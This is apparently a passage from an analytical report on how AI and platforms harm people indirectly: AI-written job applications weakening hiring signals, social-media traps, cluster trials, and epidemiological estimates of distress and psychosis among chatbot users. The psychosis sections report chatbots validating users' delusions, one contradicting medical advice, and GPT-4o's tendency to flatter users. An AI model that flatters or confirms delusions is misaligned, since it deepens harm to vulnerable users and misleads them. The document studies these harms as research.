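People can also miss out on work when job applicants use AI. In 1973, the economist Michael Spence explained how an action can convey information because it takes time, effort or money. Suppose a tailored cover letter raises the chance of winning a job by 3 percentage points, and the job would leave the worker $50 better off. Tailoring the letter is then worth $1.50. Suppose also that it takes a good programmer 50 cents' worth of time, because she quickly sees what the job involves, and a poor one $2.50 worth. Only the good programmer will bother, so employers can use the letter to tell the two apart, even if they don't care about the letter itself. Once AI writes it for free, both programmers send one and employers can no longer tell them apart that way.

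Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this on Freelancer.com, where employers advertise small jobs and workers reply with a price and a short written proposal. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin explains that employers there get around 60 applications within a few minutes, so any information beyond the price is valuable. The study's data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024.

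A language model scored proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely they fitted the job description. Galdin and Silbert set the tailoring part of the score to zero if a worker had copied the proposal from an earlier one. They then estimated how the score and the price affected a worker's chance of winning the job:

value of a better proposal = standard deviation of scores × effect of one point ÷ effect of a $1 lower price

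Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employers valued a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher the same as a price cut of $25.67. From late March 2024, they valued it at $14.85, or 42% less. The value of a single point fell by a larger percentage, from about $9.20 to $3.30, because scores had also become more spread out.

Employers had good reason to give less weight to proposals. Before ChatGPT, workers with higher-scoring proposals were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Afterwards the link disappeared, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a link as strong as the earlier one. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, the higher-scoring ones tended to come from workers who had spent less time on them.

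### A simulated market without the signal

These changes don't show who lost work. ChatGPT may also have changed which jobs employers advertised and how productive workers were, so comparing hires before and after its release would mix several effects. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model of the market before ChatGPT and removed only the information in the proposals. They assume that each worker chooses a price and an amount of writing effort to maximise

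expected gain = chance of winning × (price − cost of doing the job) − cost of writing effort

The cost of doing the job is the lowest pay the worker would accept for it. The researchers used actual hiring decisions to estimate how price and effort affect the chance of winning the job, then inferred the costs that would make each worker's choices the best ones. If someone put more effort into a proposal than the likely reward would justify for most people, the researchers inferred that this person found writing it easier and counted them as more able. They estimated that employers would pay about $52 more for a worker whose ability was one standard deviation higher.

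In the simulated market, proposals convey no information. Workers choose only a price, and employers judge them by reputation, country and how soon they responded. These three factors account for only about 3% of the differences in ability. The most able fifth of workers win 19% fewer jobs than before, and the least able fifth win 14% more. The table shows the changes for workers at the extremes of both ability and cost.

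| | Lowest-cost fifth | Highest-cost fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Most able fifth | −14.9% | −24.1% |
| Least able fifth | +13.8% | +38.6% |

Able workers with high costs lose the most because they can't compete on price and can no longer show why they are worth more. The largest gain, 38.6%, is relative to a low hiring rate, so it represents few jobs.

Counting jobs would miss nearly all of this, because the share of advertisements that lead to a hire falls only from 40.9% to 40.2%. The average winning price falls by 5%, from $108.02 to $102.68, and workers as a group end up 4% worse off, even though they no longer spend time writing proposals. Employers end up less than 1% better off, because lower prices make up for less able workers. A skilled programmer who loses a job this way sees only another rejection, and most applications on the website fail anyway.

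### How much depends on the model

The fall in the value of proposals comes fairly directly from the data. The 19% and 14% figures depend much more on the model, because nobody observed the workers' ability. Galdin and Silbert inferred it from effort, using an assumed formula for how quickly extra effort becomes burdensome. Before ChatGPT, proposals were linked to five-star ratings, which suggests that the inferred ability is real but doesn't confirm its size.

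The model also implies that over a quarter of workers would pay to do a job, which is hard to take literally. The researchers attribute this to newcomers accepting a loss to build a reputation, a motive the model leaves out. If the estimated costs are wrong, so are the predictions about who can afford to cut prices. Those predictions matter because, in the estimates, able workers tend to have somewhat higher costs. If their costs were lower, they would win many jobs on price alone, and losing the signal would hurt them much less.

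The simulation also doesn't describe what happened after 2022. It removes all the information from proposals, while real employers in 2024 still valued them more than half as much as before. It leaves out the rise in applications per job from 29 to 63 and the drop of more than half in each application's chance of success. It also doesn't let employers respond with paid trials or skills tests. The direction of the result is believable for crowded markets where employers know little about applicants, but the percentages shouldn't be applied to hiring in general.

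Newer evidence supports part of the account. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments on cover letters. AI improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but it did not lead to more interview invitations, because it mostly improved standard passages that recruiters give little weight. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters written by people. A human-written letter can therefore keep its value if recruiters can recognise it. Freelancer.com's employers could not do this directly, because the website didn't tell them who had used its AI tool.

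The economist Bo Cowgill disputes that the loss of information is inevitable. According to *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, an Empiricrafting podcast about his paper of the same name, the effect depends on who benefits most from AI. If it helps weak applicants most, everyone's letters look alike, but if skilled people also use AI more skilfully, their letters may stand out even more. A developer could test this for its own model by giving it to applicants of known ability and asking recruiters to rank their letters. The developer's logs would show how many users ask for help with cover letters, but not which other applicants lose out.

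### The price of quitting alone

Some people lose out because others use a product. A student without TikTok may miss jokes, news and invitations, and may eventually join for that reason. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) use the term "product market trap" for cases where people use a product they would prefer did not exist.

Economists usually measure the benefit of a free product by willingness to accept, the smallest payment someone would take to give it up. Willingness to pay is the most someone would pay to get something, such as a month in which nobody nearby uses TikTok. Bursztyn and colleagues measured both in experiments with over 1,000 US college students in 2023.

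The researchers gave students a reason to answer honestly. A computer drew a payment at random. If a student had asked for that amount or less, she could deactivate her account for four weeks and receive it. Otherwise she kept her account and got nothing. Asking for more than her true price couldn't raise the payment, but it could make her miss an offer she would have accepted. Only students selected at random could receive an offer, so most answers had no consequences.

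Students first said how much money they would need to quit while everyone else stayed. They then answered the same question for a case where the researchers had also asked all other participants at their university to quit. Finally, they chose between everyone keeping their accounts and everyone deactivating them, with different sums of money attached. The table gives the averages from the researchers' later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026). Positive figures are what students would need to be paid, and negative figures are what they would pay for the deactivation.

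| Four weeks' deactivation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| User quits alone | $55 | $47 |
| User quits and others are also asked to | $39 | $37 |
| Everyone taking part quits, according to users | −$24 | −$6 |
| Everyone taking part quits, according to users and non-users together | −$43 | −$9 |

The fall from $55 to $39 is the ordinary network effect: TikTok is less useful when fewer friends are on it. The change of sign in the third row needs another explanation, because losing a merely less useful product would still not be worth paying for. It follows if being left out is itself costly. For the average TikTok user,

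using it while others do − not using it while others do = $55

using it while others do − nobody using it = −$24

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

not using it while others do − nobody using it = −$24 − $55 = −$79

The average user would therefore be $79 worse off as the only person without TikTok than on a campus where nobody had it. Joining reduces the loss to $24. For Instagram, the corresponding losses are $53 and $6.

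Non-users' answers support this. If the sample had the same mix of users and non-users as the 2023 version of the study, the −$43 average implies that non-users would pay about $60 for a campus without TikTok. That is encouragingly close to $79, especially since people who avoid TikTok would presumably miss it less than its users would.

### Why ordinary measures miss the loss

The usual measure of consumer benefit uses only the first row of the table. For 1,000 TikTok users, it would show a benefit of $55,000 every four weeks, while the third row shows a loss of $24,000. Both figures can be correct because they use different baselines. The first compares using TikTok with being left out while other students use it, and the second compares using it with being on a campus where nobody does. Economists usually assume that people who don't buy a product are unaffected by it, which would make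 the two baselines the same.

A company could raise the usual measure by harming non-users. Bursztyn and colleagues note that TikTok hides comments, and X hides full threads, from people without an account. Suppose such a feature made life without the app $10 worse and did nothing for users. The payment a user would require to quit alone would rise from $55 to $65, and the app would appear more valuable.

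*How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (Donaldson, 2026) describes a theoretical model by Akerlof, Holden and Thornton of how such traps form. A few people who gain status from a platform join early, and others follow as staying away becomes a greater disadvantage. Once the trap exists, a tax equal to the harm each user causes may not end it, because one person's departure hardly changes the network. The model explains how a trap could persist, but it is not independent evidence that one exists, since the paper cites the same student survey.

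### Doubts about the valuations

Economists generally trust choices about real money more than answers to hypothetical questions, but the most important choice here was partly hypothetical, because the campus-wide deactivation would go ahead only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of a university's students. Participants in the Instagram experiment gave this a 45% chance on average, according to the 2023 version of the paper. That seems optimistic, as a planned in-person experiment at the University of Chicago had produced only 11 usable responses. Participants who thought the deactivation more likely were willing to pay more for it, which suggests that doubt about the plan did not cause the negative values.

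People also tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, which could inflate the first row of the table relative to the third. Two checks make this unlikely to explain the change of sign. Map apps, which few people use out of fear of missing out, kept a positive value even when everyone would lose them. Students also couldn't give a negative value when asked about quitting alone, so Bursztyn and colleagues recalculated the averages as if everyone who wanted no payment would have paid about $210 to quit, and the averages stayed positive, at $45 for TikTok and $18 for Instagram.

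Some students may have paid because they disapprove of other people scrolling, not because it harms them. The map apps are a weaker check on this possibility because hardly anyone disapproves of maps. Among Instagram users who would rather the platform did not exist, 76% gave fear of missing out as their main reason for still using it, compared with only 40% of TikTok users who felt the same way about TikTok.

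Which platform looks worse also depends on whether users' answers were incentivised. When choosing with money at stake, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform. When asked without money at stake, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer a world without it. Some of this difference may arise because the choices with money at stake were about a four-week break on campus, not a world without the platform. The finding that many users feel trapped is better supported than any ranking of the two apps.

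Selection bias probably inflates the estimated size of the trap. Only 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Of those who refused, 39% preferred a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who took part, so the figure for both groups together would be roughly 47%. The final Instagram sample also had only 25 non-users, too few to estimate harm to them reliably, and all participants were students. Some of the researchers have since founded a company, Nomo, that encourages groups to take breaks from social media.

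Even with these weaknesses, the method is cheap enough for an AI developer to copy. It could ask job seekers how much they would need to be paid to stop using AI for applications for a month, and then how much they would pay, or need to be paid, if every other applicant stopped too. If they would pay for everyone to stop, high usage would be poor evidence that the tool was making applicants better off. The survey would have to include people who don't use the developer's product, and the developer can't reach them through its own app.

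### When the control group is affected too

The same arithmetic shows why comparing users with non-users can mislead. Compared with a campus where nobody has TikTok, the average user is $24 worse off when everyone uses it, and would be $79 worse off as the only non-user. A researcher who randomly chose a few students to quit would conclude that TikTok was worth $55 to its users. The comparison is fair, but it misses the harm TikTok also does to the students who quit.

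Economists call such effects spillovers, and they bias hiring trials too. In the earlier example, an AI-written application wins one candidate an interview at another's expense. Galdin and Silbert cite an experiment by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton in which algorithmic help with résumés increased hires. An experiment on some workers leaves most of the market unchanged, so this result doesn't rule out a loss to applicants overall if everyone got the same help.

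The remedy is to randomise whole groups whose members affect each other, such as schools, towns or job markets. Researchers can learn more by also varying the share of people treated in each group. Suppose there are 30 separate towns, each with 1,000 job seekers and 250 interviews. Researchers give an AI writing tool to nobody in ten towns, to a random half of job seekers in another ten, and to every job seeker in the last ten. The table shows the share who get an interview if the tool only helps people get interviews at each other's expense.

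| Towns | Job seekers with the tool | Job seekers without it | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has it | – | 25% | 25% |
| Half have it | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| Everyone has it | 25% | – | 25% |

Researchers running a trial in a single town would compare 30% with 20% and report a gain of 10 percentage points. The results from towns without the tool show that half of this gap is a loss to people who didn't get the tool. Comparing the first and last rows shows that the tool creates no interviews.

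Group trials need many more people. Students at one school resemble each other, so each additional student adds less information. The usual correction is

effective sample size = people ÷ [1 + (people per group − 1) × similarity within groups]

With 10,000 students in 20 schools and a similarity of 0.02, where 0 means that schoolmates are no more alike than strangers, the effective sample is only about 910 students. The trial could reliably detect effects of roughly 0.19 standard deviations or larger. Randomising the same 10,000 students individually would lower that threshold to 0.06, but the trial would miss the spillovers. Adding schools improves precision far more than adding students to the same schools.

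Groups also have to be fairly separate. Students in the Instagram study estimated that 57% of their mutual friends on the platform attended their own college. Shutting Instagram down on one campus would therefore leave many outside connections in place and probably understate the effect of the platform's existence. Freelancer.com would be even harder to divide into separate groups, because its workers compete across the world. Researchers could randomise types of job instead of places, but many workers apply for several types.

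### What a developer could randomise

A developer controls when schools, companies and countries get a new feature, so it could stagger the release in random order, as described earlier for fake reviews. It already measures the effects of features by withholding them from randomly chosen users, but this can't detect a harm that reaches users and non-users equally. To run a trial on groups, it would need outcomes for everyone in each group, such as a school's exam results or a survey of all its pupils.

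If pupils at schools without the feature use a rival chatbot, such a trial measures the effect of one company's feature rather than the effect of AI in schools. The trial would also expose people who never signed up for the product to its effects, which raises a problem of consent. Delaying a release that would happen anyway is easier to justify than introducing a feature to see whether it does harm.

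For screening software, the developer could work with a large employer to assign vacancies at random to the software or to human recruiters. Assigning whole vacancies avoids spillovers between applicants for the same job, since rejecting one makes room for another. The employer's records would show which kinds of people got interviews and jobs under each method, a comparison that no correspondence audit provides. The records would not identify the particular applicants whom the software rejected but a recruiter would have hired. To find some of them, recruiters could also review a random sample of the software's rejections without knowing its decision, and interview anyone they would have chosen.

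## Distress among ChatGPT users: what epidemiology adds

Few records connect a person's use of a chatbot with their mental health. The nearest thing to a public count of distressed users is OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates the share of users who show signs of serious distress in a given week. OpenAI's chief executive announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. The table multiplies the shares by that total, as Platformer did, to estimate the number of people.

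| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit signs |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people more than once. The number showing at least one sign lies between 1.2 million and about 3 million. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods develop, and that its search for such rare conversations also produces false alarms.

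OpenAI does not appear to have published newer estimates. Its May 2026 update, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, reports safer responses in difficult test conversations but not how common distress is.

### Why the shares are not a number harmed

Later texts have overstated what these figures show. Gomez and colleagues describe the 0.07% as including suicidal thoughts, which OpenAI counted separately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the 0.15% for attachment as evidence that some users have developed, or risk developing, "pathological emotional dependence", a stronger term than OpenAI's. ABC7 News reports that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help 9% of the time. That number seems to come from a test on deliberately difficult conversations, in which the model met OpenAI's standard 91% of the time. OpenAI cautions that error rates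 in such tests do not represent ordinary use.

Even exact estimates would give only the prevalence of distress. Many of the people counted may have been distressed before they opened ChatGPT, and some may have opened it for that reason. Estimates collected in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* suggest that roughly 25–50% of people use chatbots for mental health, depending on whether the survey sampled the general population or only chatbot users.

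Some users may also benefit. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Flourish, an app designed to improve wellbeing. Loneliness fell over the semester in both groups, but it fell faster among people assigned to the app, even counting those who hardly used it. A general-purpose chatbot might not have the same effect, but if it does, a count of distressed users could include people it is helping.

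Prevalence can even move in the wrong direction. If careless answers drove people in crisis away from ChatGPT, the share of distressed users would fall although nobody had recovered. The share would rise if safer answers led more people in crisis to confide in ChatGPT.

### Background rates and attributable fractions

To estimate harm, epidemiologists start with incidence, the number of new cases in a period divided by the number of people who could have become cases. The background rate is the incidence among people without the exposure, and it serves as the baseline. Two formulas compare them:

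relative risk = incidence among users ÷ background rate

attributable fraction among users = (incidence among users − background rate) ÷ incidence among users

In a purely hypothetical example, 100 in every 100,000 people who don't use a chatbot develop psychosis each year, compared with 110 in every 100,000 otherwise similar users. The relative risk is 1.1, the excess is 10 cases per 100,000, and the attributable fraction is 10/110, or about 9%. Among 800 million users, that would mean 880,000 cases a year, of which 80,000 would not have occurred without the chatbot.

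Nobody could identify the 80,000 extra patients. They would have the same symptoms as the others, and a long chat history would not distinguish them, because many people who became ill for other reasons would have one too. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, an essay that compares AI to industrial pollutants, makes the same point about people harmed by low doses of a chemical.

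The chatbot may also have contributed to far more than 9% of the cases. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins warned in 1988 that counting excess cases can understate how many cases an exposure contributed to. Suppose the chatbot caused 30 of the 100 people who would have become ill anyway to become ill in March instead of November. They count as cases that year either way, so the excess is still 10. But the chatbot contributed to 40 of the 110 cases, or 36%.

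The excess can also hide prevented cases, as the average effect did for system B. If the chatbot caused 30 cases and prevented 20, the total would again rise from 100 to 110.

The difference between the number of excess cases and the number of cases the chatbot contributed to matters in lawsuits. Some US courts have looked for a relative risk above 2 before accepting that an exposure more likely than not caused a plaintiff's illness, because the attributable fraction then exceeds 50%. Greenland and Robins's argument implies that even with a lower relative risk, the exposure may more likely than not have contributed to the illness.

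Relative risk can also lead to greatly overstating harm. Suppose half the population uses a chatbot that affects nobody's health, but 60% of people about to become ill use it, perhaps because they can't sleep. Users would then have 1.5 times the incidence of non-users, and the formula would attribute a third of their cases to the chatbot.

### What OpenAI's figures lack

The 0.07% can't go into these formulas, because it is a prevalence and not an incidence. When the number of cases is steady, the two are related:

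prevalence ≈ incidence × average duration

If 560,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania each week and an episode lasts two weeks on average, about 14.6 million new episodes begin each year. If an episode lasts 26 weeks, the number is about 1.1 million. OpenAI could narrow this range by reporting how many of the users flagged in one week were also flagged in the previous one.

The formulas also need a background rate measured in the same way. Hospitals count diagnoses and researchers survey people about their symptoms, but nobody scans the private messages of people who don't use chatbots. A search engine company could apply a similar classifier to its users' queries, although people reveal less in a search than in a conversation.

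Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators at first looked for fraud and foreign influence operations, and that the company did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. OpenAI could classify the older conversations it still holds to measure a trend among users, but this would not provide a baseline from before ChatGPT existed.

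### The OpenAI and MIT studies

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had already studied emotional use more closely. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) combined an analysis of over 3 million conversations, a survey and a randomised trial. Without any person reading the conversations, a language model searched them for 25 cues, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot calling someone "honey".

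The analysis focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. The researchers compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", defined as anyone who ranked among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on a given day. Most people's conversations were fairly neutral or practical, and a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the emotional cues. Researchers would therefore learn little about the people of most concern from an average across all users.

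The survey drew 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from power users. Power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes to its voice or personality, but only a minority of either group saw it as a friend. The survey was an optional pop-up on the ChatGPT website, but Advanced Voice Mode was first available only on phones, so the survey probably missed many of the people it was about. It also included no non-users.

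In the trial, 981 people used ChatGPT for 28 days. Each was randomly assigned to one of nine groups, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal subjects, impersonal subjects or anything they liked). The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

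Phang and colleagues report that voice was associated with better wellbeing once they controlled for how long people used ChatGPT. The trial assigned people to voice or text at random, but people chose how much to use it after the trial began, and the version they received may have influenced that choice. If the engaging voice kept lonely people talking for longer, people with equal usage would no longer be similar across versions. Comparing everyone by assigned version is stronger evidence, but with about 327 people per version, it could reliably detect only effects of at least roughly 0.2 standard deviations, or somewhat smaller ones after adjusting for people's starting scores.

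The most widely reported finding was that people who used the chatbot more ended the trial lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it, as *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) summarises. Although the trial was randomised, the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, so this finding is a correlation. The worst patterns occurred among people who had already used companion chatbots, or who tended to form strong attachments and socialised little, so confounding could explain the link.

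*Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) also points out that no group in the trial went without a chatbot, so the trial could compare voice with text but not ChatGPT users with non-users. According to an article on the MIT Media Lab website, some people at OpenAI considered the study too small and not rigorously designed. According to the same article, the safety researchers' idea of nudging people to take breaks made no progress for months, until reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected. The criticism of the design was fair, but a break reminder takes little effort to add, and OpenAI could have tested it on a random half of long conversations straight away.

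### A larger trial with a warmer and a colder chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial twice as large, with a census-matched sample of 2,028 British adults. The researchers altered the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to produce five versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm, humorous and apparently emotional. People talked to one version for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised the topic (personal and emotional matters or UK policy) and whether the model remembered earlier conversations.

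The table shows the effects on two combined scores, in standard deviations. Emotional health covers depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, and social health covers loneliness and social contact.

| Comparison | Outcome | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm versions against cold ones | Emotional health | 0.00 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Warm versions against cold ones | Social health | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |
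| Emotional topics against policy | Emotional health | −0.06 | −0.11 to −0.01 |

The first result is an informative null because the interval is consistent only with very small average effects over a month. The third result is equivalent to moving someone from the middle of the ranking to about the 48th percentile. That shift may not be a harm, but if it is, it is a diffuse one.

Whether emotional conversations did harm depends on the baseline. Kirk and colleagues also followed 1,506 people who talked to the AI only once. Compared with this group, people who discussed policy for a month ended with emotional health 0.09 standard deviations better, while people who discussed their feelings ended about the same. Emotional conversations may therefore have deprived people of a benefit without making them worse off. This comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers did not randomly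 assign people to one conversation or a month of them. The interval printed for the 0.09, from 0.08 to 0.25, also looks like a misprint because it isn't centred on the estimate.

The warm versions did increase attachment. People felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The researchers also looked for people who wanted the AI more each week while liking it less, a pattern they treat as an early sign of dependency. They express the difference as a number needed to harm:

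number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk with the exposure − risk without it)

The result was 23, meaning that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more showed the pattern, a gap of about 4.3 percentage points. About 23% of all participants showed it, which makes the attributable fraction among users of the warm versions very roughly 17%. The pattern is far from a diagnosis. Some people would show it because of random fluctuations in the two sets of ratings, so only the difference between the randomised groups is evidence of an effect. The test was one-sided, with a p-value of 0.025.

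*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a smaller trial that did include people who went without a chatbot. In it, 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day for 21 days or played word games. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, but with about 90 people per group the trial could reliably detect only effects above roughly 0.4 standard deviations.

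None of these trials could measure rare crises. At OpenAI's rate of 0.07%, only one or two of Kirk and colleagues' 2,028 participants would show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. To study harms that rare, researchers have to look for people who have already become ill.

### Psychosis in medical records

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They looked for notes that mentioned AI, kept patients with a psychotic disorder and read what the clinicians had written. In 28 patients, chatbot use appeared to have made psychosis worse. Another 28 had delusions about AI without any recorded chatbot use, and 17 had used chatbots for ordinary purposes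 such as finding recipes.

The 28 patients make up 0.013% of the 215,712 people in mental health care over more than three years. Bergson and colleagues say that this "converges" with OpenAI's figures, but the match means little because the denominators differ. OpenAI's 0.07% is a share of everyone who used ChatGPT in one week, and its 0.01% is a share of messages. They also describe their own figure as conditional on a diagnosis of psychosis, but the 215,712 include people with any mental health problem, so the share among patients with psychosis would be higher.

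Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, a larger proportion than in either comparison group. Early psychosis may make people more vulnerable to a chatbot that agrees with them. Clinicians may also ask new patients more about recent behaviour than they ask patients they have treated for years. Most of the 28 had received psychiatric treatment before, and the researchers classified only three as previously healthy people in whom a chatbot had set off new symptoms. In 18 cases, they judged that it had amplified existing symptoms.

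A Danish team found a similar pattern. It searched the records of around 54,000 psychiatric patients, a total given in The Medical Republic's *Paranoid?*, and found 181 notes about chatbots. PsyPost reports that the notes concerned 126 patients, 38 of whom experienced potentially harmful consequences. The most common was worse delusions, which affected 11 patients. The 38 patients are 0.07% of the total, but the match with OpenAI's estimate is another coincidence, and the two figures are not comparable.

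Aarhus University's *New research* reports that entries describing potentially harmful use rose over time. At Vanderbilt, 24 of the 28 cases date from after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, a period that covers a little over half of the study. GPT-4o's known tendency to flatter users could explain the rise, but so could the growth in chatbot use over those years or clinicians' growing awareness of the problem.

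Both counts probably miss many cases, because clinicians don't always ask about chatbots and some patients never seek care. Neither study can give a relative risk, which would require knowing how many similar people used chatbots and stayed well. A case-control study could supply this. Suppose researchers interviewed 100 people in a first psychotic episode and 100 similar people without psychosis, and found that 40 of the patients and 25 of the others had been heavy users beforehand. Then

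odds ratio = (40 ÷ 60) ÷ (25 ÷ 75) = 2

For a rare illness, the odds ratio is close to the relative risk. The researchers would have to measure how much people used ChatGPT before their first symptoms, because psychosis often develops over months and sleepless nights can lead to long conversations.

### Case reports and the criteria for causation

Doctors published individual cases before anyone had searched medical records at scale. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Shah and Morrin regard the chatbot as one of several interacting factors, not the primary cause. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She sent it thousands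 of messages, starting three months before she reached hospital, but she also had a fever and fluctuating confusion, so doctors investigated physical causes.

Such reports work best as a warning when the illness is otherwise very rare. Doctors recognised the harm done by the drug thalidomide from a small number of babies because the limb defects were unusual. Psychosis is much more common. Even if ChatGPT harmed nobody, 800,000 of its 800 million users would develop psychosis every year at the hypothetical background rate of 100 per 100,000, and many of them would have troubling conversations on their phones. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of chatbots, concludes that the case evidence can suggest how chatbots might worsen psychosis but can't establish that they do.

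In 1965 the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill listed nine considerations for judging whether an association is causal and warned against using them as a checklist. The only one that must hold is that the cause comes before the effect. Chat logs record when a conversation took place, which most patients cannot remember, but the start of an illness is harder to date.

Hill also asked whether different studies find the same thing. The Danish and American records do show similar results, though both depended on what clinicians chose to write down. Chatbots' tendency to validate what users say is a plausible mechanism. The case would be stronger if harm rose with the dose. Heavy users do report worse outcomes, but the reasons may be unrelated to the dose. When Kirk and colleagues randomised the chatbot's warmth, attachment peaked at moderate warmth and fell at higher levels.

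Hill gave special weight to experiments. Experiments now support an effect of chatbot design on attachment, but not on psychosis. The evidence as a whole makes it likely that chatbots have worsened delusions in some people who were already vulnerable. The evidence that chatbots have raised the number of people who become psychotic is much weaker.

Estimates of the total would also depend on the shape of the dose-response curve. Suppose a study of 1 million people who use a chatbot for three hours a day found 100 extra cases per 100,000, or 1,000 in all. Another 100 million people use it for six minutes a day, a thirtieth as much. If harm is proportional to use, the lighter users have about 3.3 extra cases per 100,000, or about 3,300 in all, more than the heavy users. If harm begins only above an hour a day, the lighter users have none. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our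 time?* recounts how US regulators fought over which curve to assume for chemicals and radiation, a choice that can change an estimate by orders of magnitude. It recommends separating the scientific estimate from the decision about how much risk to accept.

### Holdouts

Unlike hospitals and universities, a developer can run a randomised holdout, in which it gives a new feature, such as memory or a warmer voice, to nearly all users and withholds it from a small random group for months. The two groups should then have the same background rate of distress, including the same share of people who were already distressed when they came to the chatbot.

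Large companies have an advantage in detecting rare harms because they have so many users. A trial with two equal groups needs about 1.6 million people in each to distinguish 100 cases per 100,000 from 110. A 1% holdout from 800 million users would contain 8 million people. Over a year, it could reliably detect an excess of about 3 cases per 100,000, if the developer knew who had become ill.

The developer usually doesn't know whether people who have left ChatGPT are in distress, because its classifier can't flag them. So in a holdout, which withholds a feature from some users, it would need to survey both the people with the feature and those without it, including anyone who has left. A holdout also can't show the effect of chatbots as a whole, since people without the feature can still use the rest of the product and its rivals, and it misses spillovers onto friends and family.

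Holdouts are better suited to testing particular safeguards. ChatGPT now suggests breaks during long sessions. *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports OpenAI's finding that teenagers paused or stopped within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where they saw a reminder. OpenAI presented this as a sign that its measures work, but some of those teenagers would have paused or stopped anyway. If users do so within the same five minutes in 40% of equally long conversations without a reminder, the reminder accounts for less than 10 percentage points. A holdout that randomly omitted some reminders would measure their effect within days.

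The average in the same OpenAI report has the weakness that Phang and colleagues identified. Teenagers use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2% of them use it for more than three hours without a break, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). If 10 million teenagers used it, nearly 200,000 of them could still be having worryingly long sessions, so a trial should report results for heavy users separately. It should define heavy users by their use before the trial, since the feature may change how much people use the chatbot.

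Developers can easily justify withholding an untested feature that may increase attachment. If a safeguard probably saves lives, such as a crisis helpline message, they should compare two versions of it instead of removing it. An independent board should be able to see early results from any trial that touches on suicide or psychosis, and to stop the trial. Users should know that such trials take place, even if they don't know which group they are in.

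### Staggered releases and health records

The staggered releases described earlier, in which randomly chosen regions get a feature first, could also use outcomes that hospitals already collect. Researchers would compare how much the early and late regions changed:

effect = change in early regions − change in late regions

Suppose that over six months, emergency visits for psychosis rise from 50 to 54 per 100,000 residents in the early regions and from 50 to 52 in the late regions, which are still waiting for the feature. Subtracting the late regions' increase from the early regions' increase gives an estimated effect of 2 visits per 100,000 residents. This removes the effect of anything that changed both sets of regions equally, such as new diagnostic rules. If a fifth of residents use the feature and it affects nobody else, the estimated effect is 10 visits per 100,000 users.

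Health authorities would only need to release totals, so no one would have to link conversations to patients. The weakness is that a small effect among users becomes a smaller one among all residents. Since visits also vary from month to month, the trial would need many regions. People could also use a virtual private network to get the feature early. Developers already release features country by country for commercial and legal reasons, but those choices aren't random, and visits may already have been following a different trend in the countries that go first.

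Linking accounts to health records would be far more precise. Researchers could follow consenting users in a country with national health registers, such as Denmark, and compare new diagnoses between people with and without a feature. An independent body could hold the key that matches the two datasets, to keep diagnoses from the developer and conversations from the health service. Bergson and colleagues call for prospective studies that include chat logs, which could show whether harmful conversations came before or after the first symptoms.

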